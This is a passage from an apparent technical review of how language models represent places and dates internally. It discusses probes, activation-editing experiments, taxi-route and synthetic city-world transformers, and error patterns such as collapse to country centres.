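$$a' = a - \bar{a}_{\text{France}} + \bar{a}_{\text{Italy}} .$$

This keeps whatever distinguishes Lyon from other French places. Moving Lyon locally requires the average change in activation per kilometre inside countries. If $y_i$ is the east-west position of place $i$ in kilometres, that change is

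$$d = \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y}_{g(i)})(a_i - \bar{a}_{g(i)})}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y}_{g(i)})^2} ,$$

and the edit $a' = a + 400d$ moves Lyon 400 km east.

The direction $d$ is usually better for editing than a probe's weights. Suppose the first number in an activation is a town's position plus some unrelated quantity, and the second is the unrelated quantity alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first and recovers the position exactly. An edit along the probe's weights would therefore raise the first number and lower the second. But a change in the town's position would affect only the first number, as an edit along $d$ does.

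A point 400 km east of Lyon is near Bergamo in Italy, and a point 400 km north is still in France but further north than Paris. The table shows the expected answers after each edit under three accounts of the model.

| Edit to Lyon | Question | One map for both scales | Country labels and a separate local position | Local position present but unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 km east, using $d$ | Which country is it in? | Italy | France | France |
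| 400 km north, using the equivalent of $d$ | Is it north of Paris? | Yes | Yes | No |
| French average replaced by Italian | Which country is it in? | Italy | Italy | Italy |

Only the eastward edit distinguishes a single map from country labels with a separate local position. A shift of 400 km is smaller than Llama-2-7B's typical error, so the test must average the answers over many cities. It also needs edits of the same length in random directions, and questions unrelated to location, such as when the city was founded. If the answers to the unrelated questions change too, the edit has damaged the activation in general.

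Gupta and colleagues ran this kind of test for time when they edited weekdays and hours in Llama-3.1-8B. The model used separate directions for the day and the hour.

### A time neuron and the last digits of a year

A neuron in a transformer layer reads the activation along one direction and writes to it along another. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons in Llama-2 whose read or write direction was close to that of a space or time probe. They found individual neurons that tracked location or date fairly well for every type of entity in their lists. Because these neurons came from training on next-word prediction alone, Gurnee and Tegmark consider them very strong evidence that the model uses spatial and temporal features.

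A neuron whose activity correlates with dates could still have little effect on the model's answers about dates. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by intervening on a neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B whose activity had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts that named a work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19". They fixed the neuron's activity at the same value on every token and repeated this for a range of values.

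The prompt supplies the century, so the test can reach only decades and years within it. Llama-2 writes numbers one digit at a time, and the next token is the decade digit. To test other scales, the prompt could stop before "19", making the model choose the century as well, or end in "196", leaving only the year within the decade. If one direction shifted the answer consistently at all three stopping points, that would be good evidence that the model uses a single timeline.

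### Moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires

*More than Correlation* describes spatial interventions on DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). The researchers trained a classifier to name a city's country from the model's last-layer activations. They then edited activations in an earlier layer, step by step, in the direction that reduced a coordinate probe's error. With GPT-Neo, the classifier became more accurate as the probe's error fell and less accurate when the edits increased it. Random edits made no difference.

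They also edited Tokyo's activation to bring the probe's prediction closer to Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change the predicted country. The edit had only a weak effect at the scale of continents and countries.

The classifier is itself a kind of probe, so a second experiment tested GPT-Neo's own next-word prediction. The prompt named a city and its administrative district and ended with "is located in the country of". Edits towards the city's true coordinates raised accuracy by 0.0018, or fewer than two extra correct answers per thousand cities, while edits away from them reduced it almost to zero. The researchers suggest that the model was already close to its best performance, so better spatial information could add little.

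The size of the edits could also explain this imbalance. For a linear probe with squared error, each step is proportional to the remaining error. If each step towards the truth removed 5% of the error and each step away added 5%, the 80 steps used in the experiment would shrink an initial error of 10 degrees to about 0.2 degrees or increase it to almost 500. The edit away from the truth would be about 50 times as large and would produce a position that doesn't exist on Earth, so it could disrupt the model even if the model doesn't use coordinates. The study reports a random control for the classifier but not for the next-word test, where edits of matching size would have helped most.

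Neither experiment tests position within a country, because every output is a country. The district name in the prompt would also make it hard to ask about provinces. A local version of the experiment could leave out the district, move Sapporo's activation towards Fukuoka, and ask which Japanese island the city is on. If the answer changed from Hokkaido to Kyushu while the country remained Japan, the model would be using position within the country.

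### Legal turns and an impossible street map

Models trained from scratch on a small, known world allow much more complete tests. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as north or south-west, but no coordinates. They made one training set from shortest paths, one from shortest paths on maps with altered street lengths, and one from random walks.

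All three models nearly always chose a legal next turn, meaning that a street leads in that direction from the current intersection. This is a weak test of whether a model has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

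They therefore tested longer sequences in two ways. The compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes routes that lead to different situations and checks whether the model accepts the continuations that are possible after only one of them. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes.

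| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by each model's routes. Their algorithm added a false street only when a route required it. The map from the random-walk model included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers above other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they randomly relabelled turns in correct routes at the model's error rate. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering Manhattan's street map.

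Detours exposed the same weakness. When 75% of the random-walk model's turns were replaced with random legal alternatives, 74% of its routes were still valid. When the replacement was always the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability, only 51% were valid. For the shortest-path model, replacing just 1% of turns with random legal alternatives reduced the share of valid routes to 69%.

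### The map inside the taxi model

For each intersection, *World Modeling in Transformers* averages the random-walk model's activations from routes that pass through it and subtracts the overall average. The paper calls the resulting direction the intersection's feature. At layer 18, comparing activations with these averages identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy on new routes.

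They then tested whether the model uses these features. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. When the taxi was at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's feature from the activation and added the other's. In 93% of 200 cases, the model output the correct move for the other intersection. It never did so without the edit, and adding a random intersection's feature instead worked in 8% of cases. Edits along a probe's weights succeeded at most 59% of the time, as these weights are better suited to reading information from activations than to changing it.

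The features also encode which moves are legal. When the researchers passed each intersection's average activation directly to the model's output stage, this produced the exact set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections. This mechanism is local because it identifies which streets leave the current intersection but not which one leads towards the destination.

The model uses a separate signal, the goal compass, for the longer range. This circular pattern in the activations encodes the direction from the current intersection to the destination, with a median error of 18.1°. When the researchers set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi followed it over the next 12 moves, also with a median error of 18.1°. They also removed the compass.

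| Shortest distance to destination | 3–6 moves | 7–11 | 12–17 | 18–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches destination, unedited model | 100% | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| Reaches destination, compass removed | 68% | 54% | 38% | 23% |
| Reaches destination, random pattern removed | 100% | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| Legal moves, compass removed | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

Without the compass, the taxi still follows real streets but reaches distant destinations much less often, so testing only local outputs would have missed the damage.

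The two models trained on shortest paths have the opposite imbalance. Their compass works, with steering errors of 26° and 23°, but at most 17% of their intersections reach 90% accuracy. Yet 97% of the routes that Vafa and colleagues obtained from the plain shortest-path model were the true shortest path. A model can therefore have either a good compass or a good map of individual intersections without the other.

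The compass encodes only the direction to one destination, so it is not a global coordinate system. But a linear probe recovers the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections from their features, with an R² of 0.988 for each. In an untrained network of the same design, the scores are 0.53 and 0.47, so some of this accuracy requires no learning. The study doesn't show that the model uses these coordinates, and the model may navigate with other features.

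### Why a good map can give bad routes

The model has features for 4,516 intersections, but 90% of their variation lies in 244 dimensions, so many of them overlap. Activating one feature also partly activates others that point in similar directions. Normally the signal for the true intersection is strong enough to keep its feature the most active. If that signal weakens or noise grows, the feature for a wrong intersection can become the most active, and the model may choose a move that is legal at that intersection but not at the true one.

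Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar features, so most confusions don't immediately lead to an illegal move, and the model can use its recent positions to recover its location. A test of legal moves can therefore miss many errors about position.

Vafa and colleagues' reconstruction used unusually difficult routes, with origins and destinations typically 32 moves apart, compared with nine in training. The position signal is especially weak when the model has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. These situations make up 0.1% of situations in training and 5.4% in the test, but they account for 57% of the routes that leave the street map.

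Several edits support this explanation. Removing the noise among the position features cut the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90% in each of the four main types of failure. Strengthening the correct position after every move raised the share of fully legal routes from 91.5% to 97.3% and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Because the second edit supplies the correct position from outside, it shows that the rest of the system works when the position is clear. Overlap between features is only part of the cause, since in 29% of the illegal moves the signal had become so weak that the leading wrong intersection had little overlap with the true one.

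The low compression score reflects errors during the continuations rather than a failure to identify the intersection where both routes ended. In all 146 pairs of routes that the researchers inspected, including the 94 that failed, the model's activations at the end of both routes identified the correct shared intersection. When the researchers kept the routes the same but moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

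The scoring rule helps explain this drop, because even rare errors can produce a very low score. A pair passes only if the model assigns a probability above 1% to every token in 30 continuations. If each token had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, about 60% of pairs would pass with continuations of 17 moves, the typical length for the nearest destinations, but only 8% would pass with continuations of 85 moves, the typical length for the farthest.

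Behaviour alone can't show that a map is incoherent. Vafa and colleagues' control with random errors ruled out a correct map with evenly scattered mistakes. But the model's mistakes cluster in difficult situations and depend on which intersections have similar features, and matching the error rate doesn't reproduce that pattern. Their behavioural finding that the model is unreliable on long routes and detours still stands. For the two shortest-path models, a poor map also remains a plausible explanation.

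A pretrained model that puts two towns in the wrong order may still represent their order correctly. To check, the researcher should probe the activations on the prompt that produced the wrong answer. If the probe recovers the right order, and strengthening the representation of the correct positions also fixes the answer, the model had the local information but failed to use it.

### Adding Atlantis to a map of cities

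The taxi models learn a single city, while *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* uses 5,075 real cities from around the world. It also adds 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis, for later tests. Small transformers learn from statements that give, for example, the distance between two cities or whether two line segments cross. Each city appears only as a code such as "c_1234", so the models must infer its position from its relations to other cities.

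The seven types of statement produce very different internal shapes. Models trained only on distances arrange the cities along threads, models trained on angles arrange them on a surface, and models trained on compass directions group them into separate clusters. A linear probe can recover coordinates from most of these models, so a good probe score is little evidence of the overall shape. Training on several tasks makes the shapes more alike. In a model trained on all seven, a world map appears along the directions of greatest variation, without any probe.

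If that model used one map for everything, it should be able to learn an Atlantis city's position from one task and use it in the others. Distances provide enough information for this, since three exact distances to cities that don't lie on one line fix a point on a flat map. But when further training covered the new cities mainly through distances, the model could use them only in questions about distance. Training on angles improved its answers on all the tasks. Training on several tasks at once didn't reliably solve the problem, because some tasks made it harder for the model to place the new cities on its existing map.

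The model had a readable world map before the new training, so a missing map didn't cause the failure. The new distances apparently changed something that only the distance task uses. A pretrained model may similarly use different information to answer how far apart two towns are than to answer which one is further north.

### Two regions with no connecting statements

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) used the same kind of world, with 5,175 cities, to test whether models connect distant regions. Yang and Park divided the cities into the Americas and the rest of the world. After the initial training, each model learned a new task, giving the angle between two line segments that each joined a pair of cities. In each training example for this task, all four cities came from the same region. The test mixed cities from both regions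 and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10°.

Yang and Park found that a model can do well on questions within each of two regions and still fail almost completely on questions across them. They trained 278 models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. All had seen statements that mixed the two regions, and their initial training losses were within 5% of each other. On new questions within a region, the median accuracy was 0.89. Across regions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and 216 models scored no higher than 0.205, which Yang and Park don't count as real success. Guessing would score 0.06, and always giving the most common angle would score 0.10.

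In a separate set of models, Yang and Park supplied each city's true coordinates to the activations, which raised accuracy across regions from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, accuracy stayed at 0.17. The correct layout can therefore make a model succeed across regions, at least when it is supplied from outside the model.

How readable a layout is turns out to be a much poorer guide to later accuracy across regions. Yang and Park fitted a linear readout of coordinates to one region and tested it on the other. Across the 278 models, neither this measure nor their other summaries of the map's shape had a correlation with that accuracy above 0.16 in absolute value. Testing a probe on a continent left out of its training is a similar measure, so the result may be weak evidence of whether a model can use the continents together.

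The most revealing control removed every statement linking a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. The models then formed a separate map for each region, with no shared coordinate frame.

| Initial training | Accuracy across regions | Models above 0.205 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements mix the regions | 0.07–0.50 | 62 of 278 |
| No statement links the regions | 0.05–0.20 | 0 of 30 |
| No links at first, linking statements added later | 0.06–0.19 | 0 of 25 |

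The counts in the second and third rows are runs of the whole procedure. There are fewer initial models than runs, because the initial models are reused with the later data in different orders.

Geometry explains part of this failure. If $x$ is the position of a city in the Americas, replacing every such position with

$$x' = Qx + t ,$$

where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection and $t$ a shift, leaves all distances within the Americas unchanged. Distances within each region therefore can't determine how the two maps fit together. Some of the other tasks do depend on orientation. One is Manhattan distance, the sum of the east-west and north-south distances, although a quarter turn leaves even that unchanged. Yang and Park stress that the data leave the relative position open, and that they haven't proved a joint map impossible.

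The scores suggest that the problem goes beyond an unknown shift. A quarter of the test score comes from comparing a segment inside the Americas with a segment inside the other region. A model could answer these questions using two maps with the right orientation, even if the distance between the maps were wrong. A model that answered all of them correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 0.30, but every run scored well below that.

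Further training on all seven tasks with cities from both regions added the missing statements, but the two maps spread into each other without merging. Yang and Park then trained one of the unlinked models to match the activations of a model that had seen both regions together, and its accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.32. Training it to match that model's answers instead left its accuracy at 0.08. The same small network could therefore hold a joint map that ordinary training on the missing relations had failed to produce.

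### What small models can show about large ones

The taxi and city models are useful because the researchers know the true world and control every training example. Their results show that a model can have an accurate map and still give bad directions, use separate mechanisms for nearby and distant goals, or learn two good regional maps that don't connect. Any of these could explain a mismatch between scales in a pretrained language model, but the results don't show which one does or how common each is.

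Unlike these training sets, ordinary text contains country names, languages and currencies, so a model can group towns without placing them on a map. Ordinary text also constantly links Europe and the Americas through trade, migration and flights, so it is unrealistic to assume that no statements connect the two continents. That assumption is more plausible for two small towns in different countries, which may be connected only through better-known cities. Yang and Park's design could test this case by allowing statements between the regions only when they involve a few large cities.

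Crowding could cause more or fewer confusions in a large model than in the taxi model, because a large model has more dimensions in which to keep places apart but must also store people, events and much else. Manhattan is only about 20 km long, so even the taxi's most distant goals are local on a map of the world.

Yang and Park repeated part of their work on Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters. Matching the deep-layer activations of a better model again improved later learning, from 0.22 to 0.40 in the smaller model. But the task was to combine facts about invented people, cities and countries, such as where someone lives and which country that city is in. Because the task involved no distances or directions, the result supports the training method rather than the findings about maps.

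The intervention methods carry over to current models more easily than the results do. A researcher could run the Lyon test on a current open model with several hundred cities, some near a border and others far inside their country, using edits of 50, 200, 400 and 1,000 km. If the model uses one map at both scales, the country it gives should change once the edit crosses the border, so cities farther from the border should need longer edits. If it uses separate country labels, the distance to the border should make no difference.

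## Reading the errors for how the representation was formed

Two maps with the same R² can be wrong in different ways. One may put every town near the centre of its country, while another places most towns accurately but puts a few on the wrong continent. The pattern of the errors helps narrow down how a model came to represent places or dates, but each pattern has more than one possible cause.

| Error pattern | Likely cause | Rival causes | Follow-up test |
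|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions collapse to country centres | Membership features | The probe ignores local order; towns in one country share names | Remove country means and refit the probe |
| All positions blur by a similar amount | The model learned, or the probe reads, only coarse components | Heavy ridge penalty; too few training names | Add components and training names, and see whether the error keeps falling |
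| A few very large misses | Wrong referent | Ordinary words in the name; the seam at 180° | Check whether the prediction lands near a namesake |
| A group keeps its order but shifts as a block | No common frame | Shrinkage towards the mean; unbalanced training names | Correct the shift on half the group and score the other half |
| Errors concentrate in some regions | Little training text about them | Few names for the probe to train on; position at the edge of the map | Equalise the probe's training names, then compare errors with mention counts |

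### Country centres or an even blur

A regression with two slopes separates collapse from blur. The researcher fits

$$\hat{y}_i = c + \alpha\,\bar{y}_{g(i)} + \beta\,(y_i - \bar{y}_{g(i)})$$

to the held-out predictions. The slope $\alpha$ measures how much of a true difference between groups survives in the predictions, and $\beta$ measures how much of a difference within a group survives. If the activations hold only membership features, $\beta$ is zero. If they hold a continuous map plus noise, the two slopes are equal, and both are close to R². Noise lowers a correlation but doesn't bias these slopes, so they are easier to compare across scales.

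Barenholtz's published figures for Llama-2-7B allow a rough estimate of both slopes. The within-group slope is the within-group correlation times the ratio of predicted to true spread, which for latitude is 0.35 × 1.5. The between-group slope can then be derived by assuming that the predictions are well calibrated overall, which is roughly true of ridge predictions.

| Llama-2-7B | Between groups, α | Within groups, β | β/α |
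|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude, by country | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Longitude, by country | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Year of death, by century | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Dates match a continuous timeline, as they did in the earlier comparison with blur. For places, the map keeps about half of each local difference, so it has partly collapsed towards country centres. However, this slope of 0.5 is far from the zero we would expect if the representation encoded only which country a place is in. Refitting the probe without country means showed that the probe causes some of the collapse.

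Shared names can also produce what looks like a collapse. Italy has 77 places called San Lorenzo, and a guess somewhere in the middle of them lowers $\beta$ but hardly affects $\alpha$.

If errors come from an even blur and are normally distributed, the median error is a fixed fraction of the root-mean-square error. For places, the fraction is 83% if errors are equally large north–south and east–west. For dates, which have only one dimension, it is 67%. Llama-2-7B's median error for year of death is 95 years and its root-mean-square error is about 210, a ratio of 45%, so a minority of very large misses must account for much of the squared error. These misses could come from people whom the model confuses with someone else, or from people who lived in ancient centuries, if the probe is less precise there. Calculating the ratio separately for each century would distinguish between these explanations.

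When the blur really is even, the usual explanation is that the model stores fine position in weak components, or that the probe can't read them. Training the probe on too few names produces the same blur. Refitting the probe on a quarter, a half and all of the names shows whether the error has levelled off. If the error is still falling at the full sample, part of the blur comes from having too few names.

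### Wrong referents and the Statue of Liberty

The map that Feuerstein and colleagues recovered from text embeddings puts Stonehenge and Machu Picchu close to their true positions but misplaces the Statue of Liberty. They suggest two causes, the statue's replicas and the ordinary words in its name, which would produce different errors.

If replicas of the Statue of Liberty are responsible for its displacement, its predicted location should be shifted toward them, and adding a phrase that identifies the original without locating it, such as "dedicated in 1886", should bring the prediction closer to New York. If the ordinary words in its name are responsible, other monuments with similar names should be displaced too, even when they have no replicas. Feuerstein and colleagues found that embedding a place's whole Wikipedia article located it better than embedding its name, but this doesn't separate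 the two causes because the article also includes the place's location. Part of the displacement may also come from the axes, which were based on only two pairs of seed places.

Ordinary words cause problems in town names as well. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* gives the example of Fully, a town in Switzerland. A probe on the name without context may read an activation that reflects the adverb more than the town.

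A gazetteer allows a more systematic check. For every miss of more than, say, 1,000 km, the researcher measures the distance from the prediction to the nearest other place with the same name, then compares it with the distances to namesakes of unrelated places. If the model has confused Verona in New Jersey with Verona in Italy, the prediction will be much closer to the other Verona than to the unrelated namesakes. Misses that land near no namesake need another explanation, such as interference between overlapping features or, for Pacific islands, the jump in longitude at 180°.

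Wrong referents should come out of the data before anyone interprets the remaining errors, because the map itself may be sound.

### A well-ordered group in the wrong place

If a probe puts all Australian cities 15 degrees too far west but in the right order, the model may lack a common frame for Australia and the rest of the world. Ordinary shrinkage could also cause this error, because a calibrated probe moves each place towards the mean longitude by about $1 - R^2$ of its distance from that mean. With an R² of 0.88, a group centred 125 degrees from the mean shifts by 15 degrees even if the model's frame has no fault. Only a much larger shift needs another explanation. For dates, logarithmic compression also moves whole centuries without changing their order.

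*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* tests directly for a missing frame by training probes only on the real cities and measuring how far the probes' predictions for the invented Atlantis cities fall from the true coordinates. The paper takes a large error to mean that the model encodes the Atlantis cities in a different subspace, a set of directions that the real cities don't use. A large error alone can't establish this, because cities encoded along the same directions with a constant offset would also produce one.

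The best-fit alignment described earlier for comparing regions can also distinguish these cases. If an average shift estimated from half of the Atlantis cities removes most of the error in the other half, the new cities are represented along the same directions as the old ones and only the offset is wrong. If they also need a rotation, the new cities have their own layout.

A model that learned relations between places instead of their positions could end up with loosely connected groups of places. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave language models relational reasoning tasks, some with invented names, and edited the activations to see how the models stored the answers. Models with more than about ten billion parameters inferred unstated relations, but they stored relations mainly as links between pairs and combined the links later, instead of computing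 a position for each item in a global coordinate system. The tasks did not test the geography that models learn in training, but if models stored it the same way, two regions with many links within them and few between them could each be well ordered and still not fit together.

### Errors concentrated in some regions

Probes tend to do worst on places outside Europe and North America. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* measured this in 2024 on Gurnee and Tegmark's world list. As Pythia models grew, the error fell on every continent, but the gaps between continents didn't clearly shrink. With Pythia-1B, errors were especially large in Oceania, South Asia and South America.

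The study also calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every country has the same error and approaches 1 when a single country has all of it. The coefficient rose with model size, and the study concludes that larger models are more geographically biased. But the coefficient measures relative differences in error, so it can rise while absolute differences shrink. If the squared error falls from 8 to 4 in one region and from 4 to 1 in another, the gap narrows from 4 to 3, yet the Gini coefficient rises from 0.17 to 0.30 because the better region improved by a larger proportion. Whether that counts as more bias depends on whether absolute or relative error matters for the purpose.

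To look for a cause, the researchers counted country names in 3.5 million samples of The Pile, Pythia's training data. Places in countries mentioned more often had smaller errors, which supports the sparse-text explanation, but the correlation was mild and not significant for the smallest model. A place's population was unrelated to its error. Southern places had larger errors, and this relationship was weaker in larger models.

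Shrinkage could produce the southern pattern without any difference in training text. Most places on the list are in the northern hemisphere, so southern ones are far from the mean latitude. With an R² of 0.76, as Barenholtz found for Pythia-2.8B, a place 50 degrees south of the mean is predicted about 12 degrees too far north on average. The effect weakens as R² rises, as the study also observed. Oceania is at a further disadvantage because it lies next to the 180° seam.

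The world list is skewed towards English-speaking countries, so the probe also has fewer examples to learn from elsewhere. A fair test would give the probe the same number of names from each region, use coordinates on a globe, and compare places that are equally far from the mean. If errors are still smaller for places that are mentioned more often, the model's training text is the better explanation.

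These models are old, and the newer evidence comes from models' answers instead of probes. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) tested models on trajectory recovery, which means filling in missing parts of a route. Models did consistently worse in regions including Africa, the Middle East, South America and South Asia than in Europe, North America and Southeast Asia. For Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models, the gap between Africa and North America reached 50%. GPT-4.1 did unusually well in South Asia, where most of the routes were hiking trails in Bhutan. Models newer than Pythia therefore still show regional inequality, but these results don't show whether it lies in the models' internal maps or in how they use them.

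### The mesh conjecture

Gurnee and Tegmark offer a more specific account of how a model might build its map. They conjecture that the structure is a "discretized hierarchical mesh", in which the model represents each place as a weighted mix of its nearest reference points at every level of detail. In symbols,

$$a(x) = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{k} w_{\ell k}(x)\, v_{\ell k} ,$$

where $v_{\ell k}$ is the direction for reference point $k$ at level $\ell$. The weights at each level add up to 1, and only the points nearest to position $x$ have weights above zero. Larger models would have more reference points and more levels, down to neighbourhoods in cities.

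If one level has reference points every 400 km along a west-east line, a town 100 km from one point and 300 km from the next has weights of 0.75 and 0.25. A probe that assigns each reference point its true position then predicts 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 400 = 100 km, which is the town's true position. A linear probe can therefore recover a perfect map from a mesh with weights like these, even though the directions for the reference points are unrelated to one another.

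The conjecture doesn't specify the weights, and other weights would produce errors in the probe's predictions. If the weights fall with the square of the distance, the same town has weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the probe puts it at 40 km. Predictions would bunch around the reference points, with no error at those points or halfway between them. Pure membership is the extreme case, where each place gets all of its weight from a single point.

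A cell is the stretch between two neighbouring points. Moving east through one cell changes the activation by $v_2 - v_1$, and moving east through the next changes it by $v_3 - v_2$. If the $v$'s are at right angles and of equal length, then along a direction fitted in the first cell alone, eastward movement in the next cell appears as westward movement at half the true rate, and movement in more distant cells doesn't appear at all. Coarser levels span several cells and would partly offset these errors.

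| | Pure country membership | Hierarchical mesh | Smooth, flat position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two towns 50 km apart across a border | As far apart as the countries' centres | About 50 km apart | About 50 km apart |
| Predictions inside a cell or country | All at one point | Spread out, possibly bunched near reference points | Spread evenly |
| Direction fitted in one small region, used in a distant one | No direction to fit | Works only through coarse levels | Works fully |
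| Error inside a block left out of training | Large throughout | Grows with distance from the block's edge | No growth |

The border prediction assumes that towns on both sides share reference points. If each country has its own, the errors will again jump at the border, and the mesh will amount to a more detailed form of country membership.

The most useful prediction in the table is that the error grows toward the middle of a left-out block. Places near the edge still depend on reference points that the probe has seen, but places deep inside depend on points with no fitted position, so only the coarser levels locate them. The distance over which the error grows would therefore show the mesh spacing. A curved map could also produce growing errors, so the direction test is also needed.

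Distances between activations can be used to test how the representation was formed without a probe. Each level adds little to the distance between the activations for two places if the places are much closer together than the level's spacing, and a roughly constant amount if they are much farther apart. If each level has twice the spacing of the one below and all levels are equally strong, every doubling of the true distance adds about the same amount to the squared distance between activations. If the representation of position were instead smooth and flat, every doubling would multiply the squared distance by four.

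Barenholtz's refitted probe ordered towns in many countries with one set of weights. This doesn't show which of these accounts is right, because a probe with 4,096 weights can learn a separate position for each of many reference points.

Gurnee and Tegmark also suggest examining checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, to find out when membership features become a coherent layout. The two slopes are well suited to this because $\alpha$ will rise well before $\beta$ if the model learns countries first and arranges towns later, whereas they will rise together if it gradually sharpens a continuous map.

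### Features that cover an area

A mesh should be visible in the features. In *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025) searched Mistral-7B-Instruct, another model that is now old, for features tied to geographic areas. They used 20,343 place names from the United Kingdom, Italy and four north-eastern US states. Each prompt gave a place's name and region, such as the province for Italian places, and they averaged activations over all tokens.

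To find geographic patterns, they calculated Moran's I, a measure of whether neighbouring places have similar values:

$$I = \frac{n}{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}} \cdot \frac{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}(z_i - \bar{z})(z_j - \bar{z})}{\sum_i (z_i - \bar{z})^2} .$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of a neuron or feature for place $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is above zero only when places $i$ and $j$ are near each other. A score close to 0 means no spatial pattern. Across three layers, 15% of the neurons scored at least 0.3. Many of these responded to several unrelated areas, such as New York State and Northern Ireland.

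De Sabbata and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer to separate these mixtures. They describe four of its features:

- Wales, which the prompts named
- southern Italy, which they didn't
- north-east Italy together with north-west England
- large cities, including New York, London and Milan

De Sabbata and colleagues found a clear spatial pattern in only 67 of the 32,768 features (0.2%) and infer that the model represents geography sparsely and diffusely. But 99.53% of the features were zero for every place, so the 67 are more than two-fifths of the roughly 154 that were ever active. The autoencoder allowed up to 2,048 active features per name, far more than 154, so this limit did not affect the result. They call the experiments preliminary and say that the decomposition needs work.

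The geographic extents of these features give the mesh little support. The southern Italy feature covers an area larger than the provinces in the prompt, as any hierarchy requires, but it is high in the south and low in the centre and north, which looks more like membership in a region than a weight that fades with distance. Some individual neurons do change gradually from northern to southern Italy, but a smooth coordinate would produce that too. None of the four features is finer than the regions in the prompts, so they don't test the lower levels of a mesh.

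The prompts are another difficulty because those for towns in the same province all include the province's name, and averaging over tokens carries it into the activation. A feature for southern Italy may therefore just respond to the names of southern provinces. Shuffling the values among the towns of each province and recalculating Moran's I would show how much of the pattern comes from province names. A better test of the mesh would be to prompt a current model with only the town names, find the centre of each feature's area, and check whether the weighted average of those centres gives a town's position within its province.

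The neurons that Gurnee and Tegmark studied also suggest coarse features. They set single neurons in Llama-2-7B to zero and recorded where next-word prediction worsened most. For one space neuron, the word to be predicted in seven of the ten worst passages was "Europe", "Western" or "Southern". For another, all ten passages were about climate, and in seven the model had to predict the code for a tropical climate type. A neuron that tracks location well may therefore help predict text about climate, so a feature that covers a geographic area need not be part of a map.

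### Reno, San Diego and the states between

People make errors of scale too. Stevens and Coupe (1978) asked people in San Diego to draw the direction to Reno, Nevada. Most drew it to the north-east, although Reno lies to the north-west. They proposed that people remember where the states are and work out where the cities are from that. Since most of California is west of Nevada, San Diego seems to be west of Reno.

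In *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B such questions, repeating each one ten times. Seven questions concerned pairs of cities whose larger regions suggest the wrong answer, and seven were controls.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region suggests the wrong answer | 16% | 33% | 7% |
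| Controls | 86% | 86% | 89% |
| San Diego to Reno | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The misleading pairs were also harder because they lay closer to due north, south, east or west, at 12 degrees away on average compared with 19 for the controls, which made the correct diagonal less obvious. But this can't fully explain the errors. Lisbon to New York, Monaco to Chicago and Rome to Philadelphia are all about 2 degrees from due west, yet all three models always got the Lisbon pair right and the other two wrong. This pattern fits the common belief that southern Europe is south of the northern United States.

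These results come from the models' answers, which may not reflect the map in the activations. For example, GPT-4 gave correct coordinates for Portland and Toronto but the wrong direction between them. The models may also have learned people's mistakes from text.

The same idea can be used to test a probe's two slopes. The centres of California and Nevada are at roughly 120° W and 117° W, so Nevada's is 3 degrees further east. Relative to their state centres, though, Reno is 5.6 degrees further west than San Diego. The probe's predicted longitude for Reno minus its prediction for San Diego is therefore $3\alpha - 5.6\beta$, and it correctly places Reno to the west only if $\beta/\alpha$ exceeds 0.54. Llama-2-7B's ratio for longitude within countries is about 0.4. If the ratio were the same within states, the probe would make the human error of placing Reno east of San Diego.

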